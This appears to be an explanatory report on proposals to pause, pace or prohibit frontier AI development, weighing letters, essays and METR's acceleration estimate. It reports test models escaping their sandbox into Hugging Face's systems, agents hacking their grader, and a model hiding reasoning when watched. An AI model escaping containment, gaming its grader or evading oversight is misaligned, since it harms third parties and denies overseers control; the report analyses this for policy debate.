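# Slowing the development of advanced AI and withholding the knowledge to build it

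## What is meant by pausing, pacing and prohibiting AI development

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners think that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to make it safe, and that developers and governments should deliberately slow its development. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were endorsing some kind of slowdown. A smaller group also wants to restrict what researchers publish and teach about building the most advanced systems.

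People use "pause", "pace", "slow down" and "ban" for demands that have little in common, and a reader who relies on headlines will misunderstand some of them. Telling the demands apart requires some background on how companies build AI systems, because they apply to different parts of that process.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

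Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of fragments of text and code (tokens) through a very large network of adjustable numbers (parameters). At each step the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that similar predictions would be a little better. The network picks up whatever patterns help with prediction, without anyone writing in the rules of grammar or chemistry, and the developer has to test it afterwards to find out what it has learned.

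The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem. A grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage is much of what turns a text predictor into an agent, a system that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

A score, however, only stands in for what the developer wants. Alignment means making a model's goals and behaviour match its developers' intentions, and misalignment is the failure to do so. OpenAI disclosed a case of misalignment in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two models OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI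 models and data. The models had not been asked to attack Hugging Face, but had inferred that it might hold solutions to the test, according to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Progress at the frontier comes from computing power and better methods. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better methods, such as a more efficient network design, cleaner data or a better way of scoring the model's attempts, let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, or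 greater capability with the same number.

Compute is a measure of the input to AI development. Researchers often measure a model's capabilities by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Anyone who wants to slow "progress" has to decide which of these quantities should grow more slowly.

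Three further terms describe where the process might lead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive fields. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Nolan notes that, according to research Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code the company merged. Writing code is only part of research, so this is not the full loop, but it explains why the more recent calls for a slowdown focus on automated research when the 2023 letter did not.

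### Four public calls

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training models above a given size, and can expire on a set date. Pacing means keeping capability progress slower than is technically possible, without necessarily stopping it, and could continue for as long as progress does. A prohibition is a ban with no fixed end, which lifts only when someone shows that stated conditions hold. The best-known calls for such measures fit these definitions only roughly.

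The oldest and clearest call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety rules with outside experts. Fortune (2023) reported that early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures.

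The open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. Its signatories expressly disclaimed "a pause on AI development in general", and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that the letter did not ask anyone to withdraw products already on the market. Because power has no unit, the FAQ explains "more powerful than GPT-4" in terms of training compute, which it considers a good proxy. A pause could therefore cover training runs above some compute threshold, though the FAQ does not specify one. It also concedes that the letter's wider reforms, such as new regulators and an auditing system, would take longer than six months.

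For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope that the pause would happen. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Others signed to give cautious companies a justification for slowing down, or to get regulators moving. This was a course paper without peer review, and its respondents were self-selected, so we cannot infer from it what share of all signatories felt this way. It does show that a signature on such a letter is weak evidence of support for its literal demand.

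The same institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition in October 2025. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no date or compute threshold. It was launched on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The deliberately unusual coalition includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,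 2026). One of the institute's pages shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another shows 134,015.

This demand does not cover current models and products. A company could release a better model every month and still honour the statement, so long as it was not developing superintelligence. The preamble describes superintelligence as systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement says "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar that developers would reach sooner. Neither text gives a test for superintelligence or names a body that would decide when scientists agree. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a statement on extinction risk in 2023, described the resulting dispute in its newsletter. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that the statement did not explain how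 to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out the details.

Even its supporters describe it in different ways. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the announcement that experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Drug regulation works roughly as Russell describes. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, and few people call that a ban on drugs. But until someone has the job of judging the evidence on superintelligence, a developer has no way to meet the conditions, so "ban" is the more accurate word.

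*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from inside the AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The total passed 1,200 within a day or so. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the rival labs' talk of doom the same day.

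Support was broad among leaders but limited among other employees. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi cites a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. Trask estimated that 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Gold's CNN article, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), nonetheless presented the request as a plea to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that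 "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

The published comments show that supporters of that wording disagree widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly because it made the possible need for coordination common knowledge, and he wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The Decoder also found more doubtful comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and worried that they would sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked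 reaction to a crisis. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 statement for its lack of detail and was by then working at OpenAI, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

Six weeks later one of the signatories, Amodei (2026), dropped the "not yet" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He set out three steps: evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide.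 He did not ask for a training halt of any length, and he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and turns to proposals for legislation.

The essay has one author, so its wider support has to be judged from endorsements, which Berkowitz (2026) collected in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who now runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, approved of the direction and said the details needed working through. Berkowitz reasonably wondered whether any of them meant the same thing by "slow". In September Anthropic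 committed on its own only to the embedded evaluators. The commentary in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the company had agreed to let others watch it, which is different from slowing down. Amodei would reply that no one can trust a promise to slow down without a way of checking it. That is a reasonable defence of the order of his steps, but the slowdown itself still depends on other people.

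### Two cases that separate the terms

A developer that withholds a finished model from customers for six months while training its successor has not paused by the standard of the 2023 letter, because the letter's demand concerned training. The developer has also done nothing that the 2025 statement requires, since a prohibition on developing superintelligence applies whether or not anyone sells the result.

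Amodei's proposal is ambiguous about whether delaying a model's release for six months of safety work counts as pacing. His main demand is a slower rise in capabilities, which the delay does not achieve because the company's best internal model keeps improving on the old schedule. Yet he also describes pacing as taking adequate time to safeguard models, and the delay sounds much like that. Musk seems to have had a similar approach in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment.

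A delayed release protects people from customers who would misuse the model. It might also slow progress a little, since sales help to pay for the next training run. It does much less about the danger that *Pacing the Frontier* describes, because the models that speed up AI research do that work inside the company before release. It also doesn't contain a model that escapes during testing. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. So it seems wrong to count delayed releases as pacing without evidence that internal progress has slowed as well. The same caution applies to the US government's interventions in mid-2026, which restricted access to finished models but did not limit training. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the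 full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities.

If every developer stopped training models above some size but kept selling the ones it had, that would be a pause in the full sense. It is almost exactly what the 2023 signatories wanted, although people who think an "AI pause" means shutting down chatbots would not recognise it. It goes well beyond what Amodei asks for. If superintelligence needs larger training runs, such a pause would also keep developers from reaching it while the pause lasted, but the 2025 signatories did not demand this and would not regard the end of the pause as permission to proceed.

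Capabilities would probably still rise slowly during such a halt. Developers could connect existing models to better tools or let them spend longer on each problem, and researchers could keep testing new methods in small experiments. The effect of the halt would also depend heavily on how the rule was worded. If it counted only new pretraining runs, a developer could make an old model considerably more capable through months of further reinforcement learning. The 2023 wording would cover this, because it refers to how powerful the resulting system is. A compute threshold might miss it, depending on whether the rule adds the later training to the original total.

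### Limits on computing power and limits on knowledge

The compute threshold has another weakness, which is that methods keep improving underneath it. A simple way to see this is to treat a model's capability as depending on effective compute, the product of the operations a developer spends (C) and the efficiency of its methods (A):

effective compute = C × A

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a dangerous capability takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. The cap initially blocks that capability. If methods then become three times as efficient each year (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the same capability takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 10²⁵ after two, which the cap allows. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or find a way to slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency (A).

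Limits on knowledge aim at A. They could cover the publication of new training methods or, in the more drastic proposals, the teaching of the field. But they leave C unrestricted, so a developer that learns nothing new can still raise it by buying more chips. The two inputs also differ in how a government could control them. Chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, house and supply with power, while a method can fit in a few pages and can't be withdrawn once many people have read it.

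None of the three collective statements calls for an end to publishing or teaching. The 2023 signatories wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, and the other two statements left the choice of tools open. Amodei comes closest to limiting both computing power and knowledge, but only for China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also backs stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a new model on the outputs of someone else's).

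With recursive self-improvement, AI systems running on chips would do the research that produces new methods, so a developer could turn computing power into methods without hiring anyone. A limit on computing power would then also slow the discovery of methods, because it would restrict how many automated researchers a developer could run. A limit on what people publish or teach would affect only the research that people still do.

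## The argument that safety work needs more time

Most people who want to slow AI development make some version of the argument that safety work is behind and needs time to catch up. The full argument has four premises.

1. AI capability is advancing toward systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. The means to understand and control such systems are advancing more slowly.
3. Some safety work needs calendar time, and money cannot replace it.
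4. People would use the time gained from a slowdown to do that work.

The argument assumes that safety work is lagging behind AI development, that money alone can't close the gap, and that developers would use the extra time to improve safety. If money were enough, a developer could hire more safety researchers and carry on at full speed. If developers spent the extra months polishing products, they would face the same danger later with the same safeguards. The argument doesn't require certainty that a catastrophe is coming, since a modest chance of an enormous loss can justify a long delay.

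In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find a narrower argument in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter: that AI companies are close to fully automating their own research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that the option to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. They take this seriously enough to want the US government to prepare. But they also think good preparation might make the risks manageable even while capabilities advance faster than they do today, in which case slowing down might not be needed.

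### From a year or two to several decades

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued for slowing down before it was popular. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she criticized a double standard among people who feared extinction from AI. They were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a safe machine capable of taking over the world, but they dismissed slowing everyone else down as hopelessly ambitious. Grace thought it was far from obvious that slowing others down was harder. She had no strong view on whether any particular measure was wise, but her first guess was a strong "probably" on whether people should try.

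Much of Grace's positive case is that restraint is common. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries hold back human cloning and genetic modification without a treaty. Even without deliberate restraint, valuable technologies often go undeveloped for years because nobody pursues them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Her examples refute the idea that valuable technologies can't be slowed, but they are weaker evidence that advanced AI can be, since a strep vaccine gives its owner no lead over a rival.

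She also uses "slowing down" in a broad sense that includes moving researchers and money from dangerous projects to other AI work, and halting one category of work until there is good reason to think it safe. Both would change which research happens first, even if the field as a whole remained active.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, wants far more time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. They add that nobody can read a goal off a model's parameters or write one into them. As evidence that alignment is out of reach, they point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users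 can still "jailbreak" frontier models by wording requests to get answers the developer tried to block, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. The researchers therefore want a worldwide halt for as long as alignment takes, which could be decades.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal between these extremes in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario that its authors present as a recommendation and not as a prediction. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the US and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the core of it as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Companies would also have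 to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. (The weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model.)

The plan is closer to pacing than to a pause, as this report defines those terms, because the essay describes several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research.

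Amodei asks for less than others who make this argument. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he had called the progress of AI inexorable, writing, "We can’t stop the bus, but we can steer it." By September 2026 he also wanted to slow it down, because AI research had been accelerating since roughly that summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. In November he added that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

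Some groups ask for a year or two, others for a decade or several decades, mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks researchers know broadly what to do and need time to do it. The MIRI team thinks nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than its designers.

### Is progress speeding up?

Progress in AI has been fast. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. It is harder to establish whether progress is also accelerating, because the companies have not released their best models.

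The most direct evidence comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not rule out a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

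The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

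METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a second-hand account on a small news site, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Benchmarks mostly use tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the index may overstate progress on other tasks. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

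Readers cannot settle these doubts for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment*, METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important number in the debate.

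Still, Anthropic's own estimates lie in the same range. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the later figures as at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and then 1.9 once METR added newer internal models. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

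The largest productivity estimates are the least reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Is a feedback loop taking hold?

A company can double its research speed once, by giving every researcher a very good assistant, without starting a loop in which each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last. Such a loop requires AI to speed up research by more than the research gets harder.

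If each step up in capability makes research f times as fast, but the next step takes d times as much research, then each step lasts d/f times as long as the one before. With f = 2 and d = 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, so a first step of 12 months is followed by steps of 9 months and just under 7. With f = 1.2 and the same d, the ratio is 1.25, and the steps take 12, 15 and nearly 19 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates in the first and slows down in the second.

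Several critics think that AI research resembles the second case. Noahpinion collects their arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that returns to research diminish, and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

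METR's report undercuts Naam's claim that nothing was accelerating, at least for Anthropic, but it is a much weaker answer to the point about diminishing returns. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of them had changed several times during the assessment and that it had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes on its own. This evidence suggests that faster progress is likely and a runaway loop is possible. The argument for more time requires only faster progress, or even progress at the old pace if it leads to dangerous AI.

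The argument relies most on judgement when it predicts how dangerous future models will be. METR and Anthropic agree that the models of July 2026 were not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rates the catastrophic risks from them as low. Amodei worries about their successors. He thinks, though he offers no calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

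The MIRI team looks further ahead and cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything. Researchers have no track record of predicting events like this, so the survey can't establish whether 10% is the right number, but it does show that the fear is common among people who know the technology. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

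### Is control falling behind?

Nobody has an index of how well developers can control AI systems to compare with the index of capability. The claim that control is falling behind therefore rests on incidents and on how well existing safety methods work on newer models.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-known incident. Besides the break-in, Amodei stresses how the agents behaved as a group. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Carelessness at OpenAI is therefore a poor explanation for all of them, even if OpenAI secured this test badly and better security would have kept the agents in. But the incidents don't show that control is getting worse relative to capability.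 Developers are also running many more agents on harder tasks, so incidents would rise even if each agent behaved as well as before.

Developers mainly judge whether a model is safe by watching how it behaves in tests and by reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

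A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Models tend to get better at spotting artificial situations as their general capability improves, so the tests will become less informative with each generation unless testers make them more realistic at the same rate. Anthropic once explained the underlying difficulty using chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Rodriguez's account is second-hand and concerns a single model, but it is stronger evidence than the attack because it describes safety methods becoming less effective as the models improve.

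Anthropic's own warning system gives another reason for concern. The company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. In August it said that its models had not reached the threshold. METR thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July already had, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the evidence from the later assessment shows that Anthropic has now crossed it. Noticing a few months late would matter little if progress were slow. But the precautions depend on knowing when the threshold has been reached, and the company with the best data in the world could not say with confidence whether it had been.

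There is also evidence against this argument. Researchers have far better material to study than they did in 2023, and Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. So the means of control are improving, possibly faster than ever. Judging by the Astra tests, they are probably improving more slowly than capability, but nobody has measured this.

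### What money cannot buy

Advocates of a slowdown have to explain why a well-funded company that is behind on safety can't catch up just by hiring more people.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei would use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and more testing and evaluation. A developer can speed up much of the testing by running more tests at once. But interpretability research may be serial, with each insight depending on the one before, in which case a hundred people may finish hardly sooner than ten. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the question of whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research. Nobody knows whether it does, but if so, Amodei's extra year or two would achieve very little.

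The case for calendar time is stronger for laws and institutions. Legislatures need months or years to write rules, and the public needs time to decide what it wants from the technology. More money for safety teams would not speed up either process. Amodei mentions both needs, and Kokotajlo speaks of giving society time to prepare.

Safety work also needs more time because new models are developed so quickly. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models completed training in July, August–September and September–October. If a thorough examination of a model takes three months, the examiners of the July model would finish after its two successors existed. A second team would let the company examine two models at once, but it would not shorten a three-month observation. Rodriguez notes that each cycle leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next one.

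But more money could still help. In his post on the July letter, thezvi wrote that the labs were massively underinvesting in alignment and that shifting resources to it would serve their own interests. If he is right, developers could close part of the gap now, without a coordinated slowdown or a treaty. Anyone who argues that only more time will help should first explain why the companies haven't tried spending more.

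### Safety research on the newest models, and by them

Grace, who wanted a slowdown, listed an objection to it that is still persuasive. Safety work may go best just before dangerous systems arrive, because researchers then have similar systems to study. If so, the best strategy would be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, stop, and do the safety work there.

Amodei rejected the 2023 pause for this reason. He thinks the objection no longer holds, since current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. But anyone who wants to keep going can use the same reasoning next year, because next year's models will be more informative still. A developer who uses it honestly has to say in advance which capabilities would count as close enough.

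The MIRI team's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about when the hardest alignment problems will appear. The team expects them only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, nobody can safely build models advanced enough to study them in, and the work has to proceed on weaker models and theory, however long that takes. If Amodei is right that today's failures are early versions of later ones, researchers can learn most of what they need from models that already exist or soon will. This is probably the most important dispute between those who want to pace AI and those who want to prohibit superintelligence, and no experiment on current models can fully settle it.

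If AI can speed up the research that makes models more capable, it might speed up safety research too. That could make extra years unnecessary, but it could also make each month of delay more useful. One commentator whom thezvi quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, like slightly delaying a roller coaster, but he changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment and interpretability researchers he knew. He came to think that six more months "might decide how this goes", as long as the delay comes when models are useful enough to help and not yet dangerous.

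It is less clear whether automation helps safety as much as capability. The acceleration METR found was on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. In much safety research, it is harder to check. If a new training method makes a model stop lying in tests, the researcher still has to find out whether the model became honest or just better at recognising tests. AI can run such experiments faster, but someone has to judge the results, and a model with unknown goals is poorly suited to do so. Automation therefore seems likely to widen the gap between capability and safety unless developers direct it at safety.

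Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also wants humans to stay in control, relies heavily on AI-assisted safety. According to thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak would have aligned AIs monitor the others and stay ahead of misaligned ones. But Barak expects humans to lose control on the current path. Although his account of AI-assisted safety is one of the more optimistic ones, it also depends on a slowdown. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

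### Would anyone use the time?

The evidence that extra time would go to safety work is mostly promises. Amodei says that the stakes are too high for pacing to be "an empty exercise", and signatories of the July letter plainly want to use the time well. But a slowdown does not by itself move anyone from capability research to safety. Researchers who could no longer train larger models might instead work on making existing ones cheaper or better at selling products. OpenAI did tighten its security and run more safety tests when it paused its largest training run for a few weeks, according to Rodriguez, which suggests that a company can use a short pause productively.

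The AI Futures Project would address this by making companies open their research to outsiders, who could see whether they were doing safety work. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has since started working with, might do the same on a smaller scale. Neither measure requires companies to fund safety work, although both would embarrass a company that spent nothing on it.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that some of the work would help. Responding to the letter's hope of developing security measures and strengthening oversight, he wrote that human security measures would be utterly futile once recursive self-improvement was well under way. On his view, time spent improving security is wasted unless people also solve alignment or decide not to build the system. People who expect capabilities to rise more slowly and less explosively have more reason to value security measures.

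### When a slowdown buys enough time

Suppose that dangerous AI is 3 years away at the present pace and that the necessary safety work takes 5 years. The danger then arrives 2 years before the work is finished. If developers halve the pace of capability progress, the danger is 6 years away and safety researchers finish a year before it arrives.

This assumes that safety work continues at full speed. Suppose instead that it slows to 70% of that speed, because researchers get new models less often and have weaker AI assistants. The 6 years would yield only 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 years' worth of safety work, which is not enough.

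In general, let T be the years until danger at the present pace, S the years of safety work needed, r the new pace of capability progress as a fraction of the old one, and s the same fraction for safety work. The slowdown succeeds if

s × T / r ≥ S, or equivalently s / r ≥ S / T.

With T = 3 and S = 5, safety work has to run at least 1.67 times as fast as capability progress, relative to their present speeds. Halving the pace of capability progress gives a ratio of 2 if safety work continues at its present speed, but only 1.4 if safety work falls to 70% of that speed, which is too low. With safety work at 70%, developers would have to cut capability progress to 42% of its present pace, which would put the danger a little over 7 years away. If safety work slows exactly as much as capability progress, the ratio is 1 and the slowdown does not help, however long it lasts.

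Slowing capability progress and speeding up safety work can therefore partly substitute for each other. A developer that kept its present pace but did safety work 1.67 times as fast would meet the same condition, so it matters whether the labs are underinvesting in safety. On these numbers, Amodei's two extra years would be just enough if safety work did not slow down, and one extra year would be too few. The AI Futures Project's delay from 2030 to 2040 turns roughly 4 years into 14, which would be enough even if safety work slowed greatly. If alignment needs 30 years of serial research, even 14 years would be too few.

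All of these numbers are invented except the two dates, which come from a scenario. The example also holds the "present pace" fixed, but METR's findings suggest that the pace is increasing. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, halving its pace would only return it to the earlier rate. In November 2025, before METR had measured any acceleration, the MIRI team already thought that alignment was not on track.

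## What a slowdown costs even if everyone joins it

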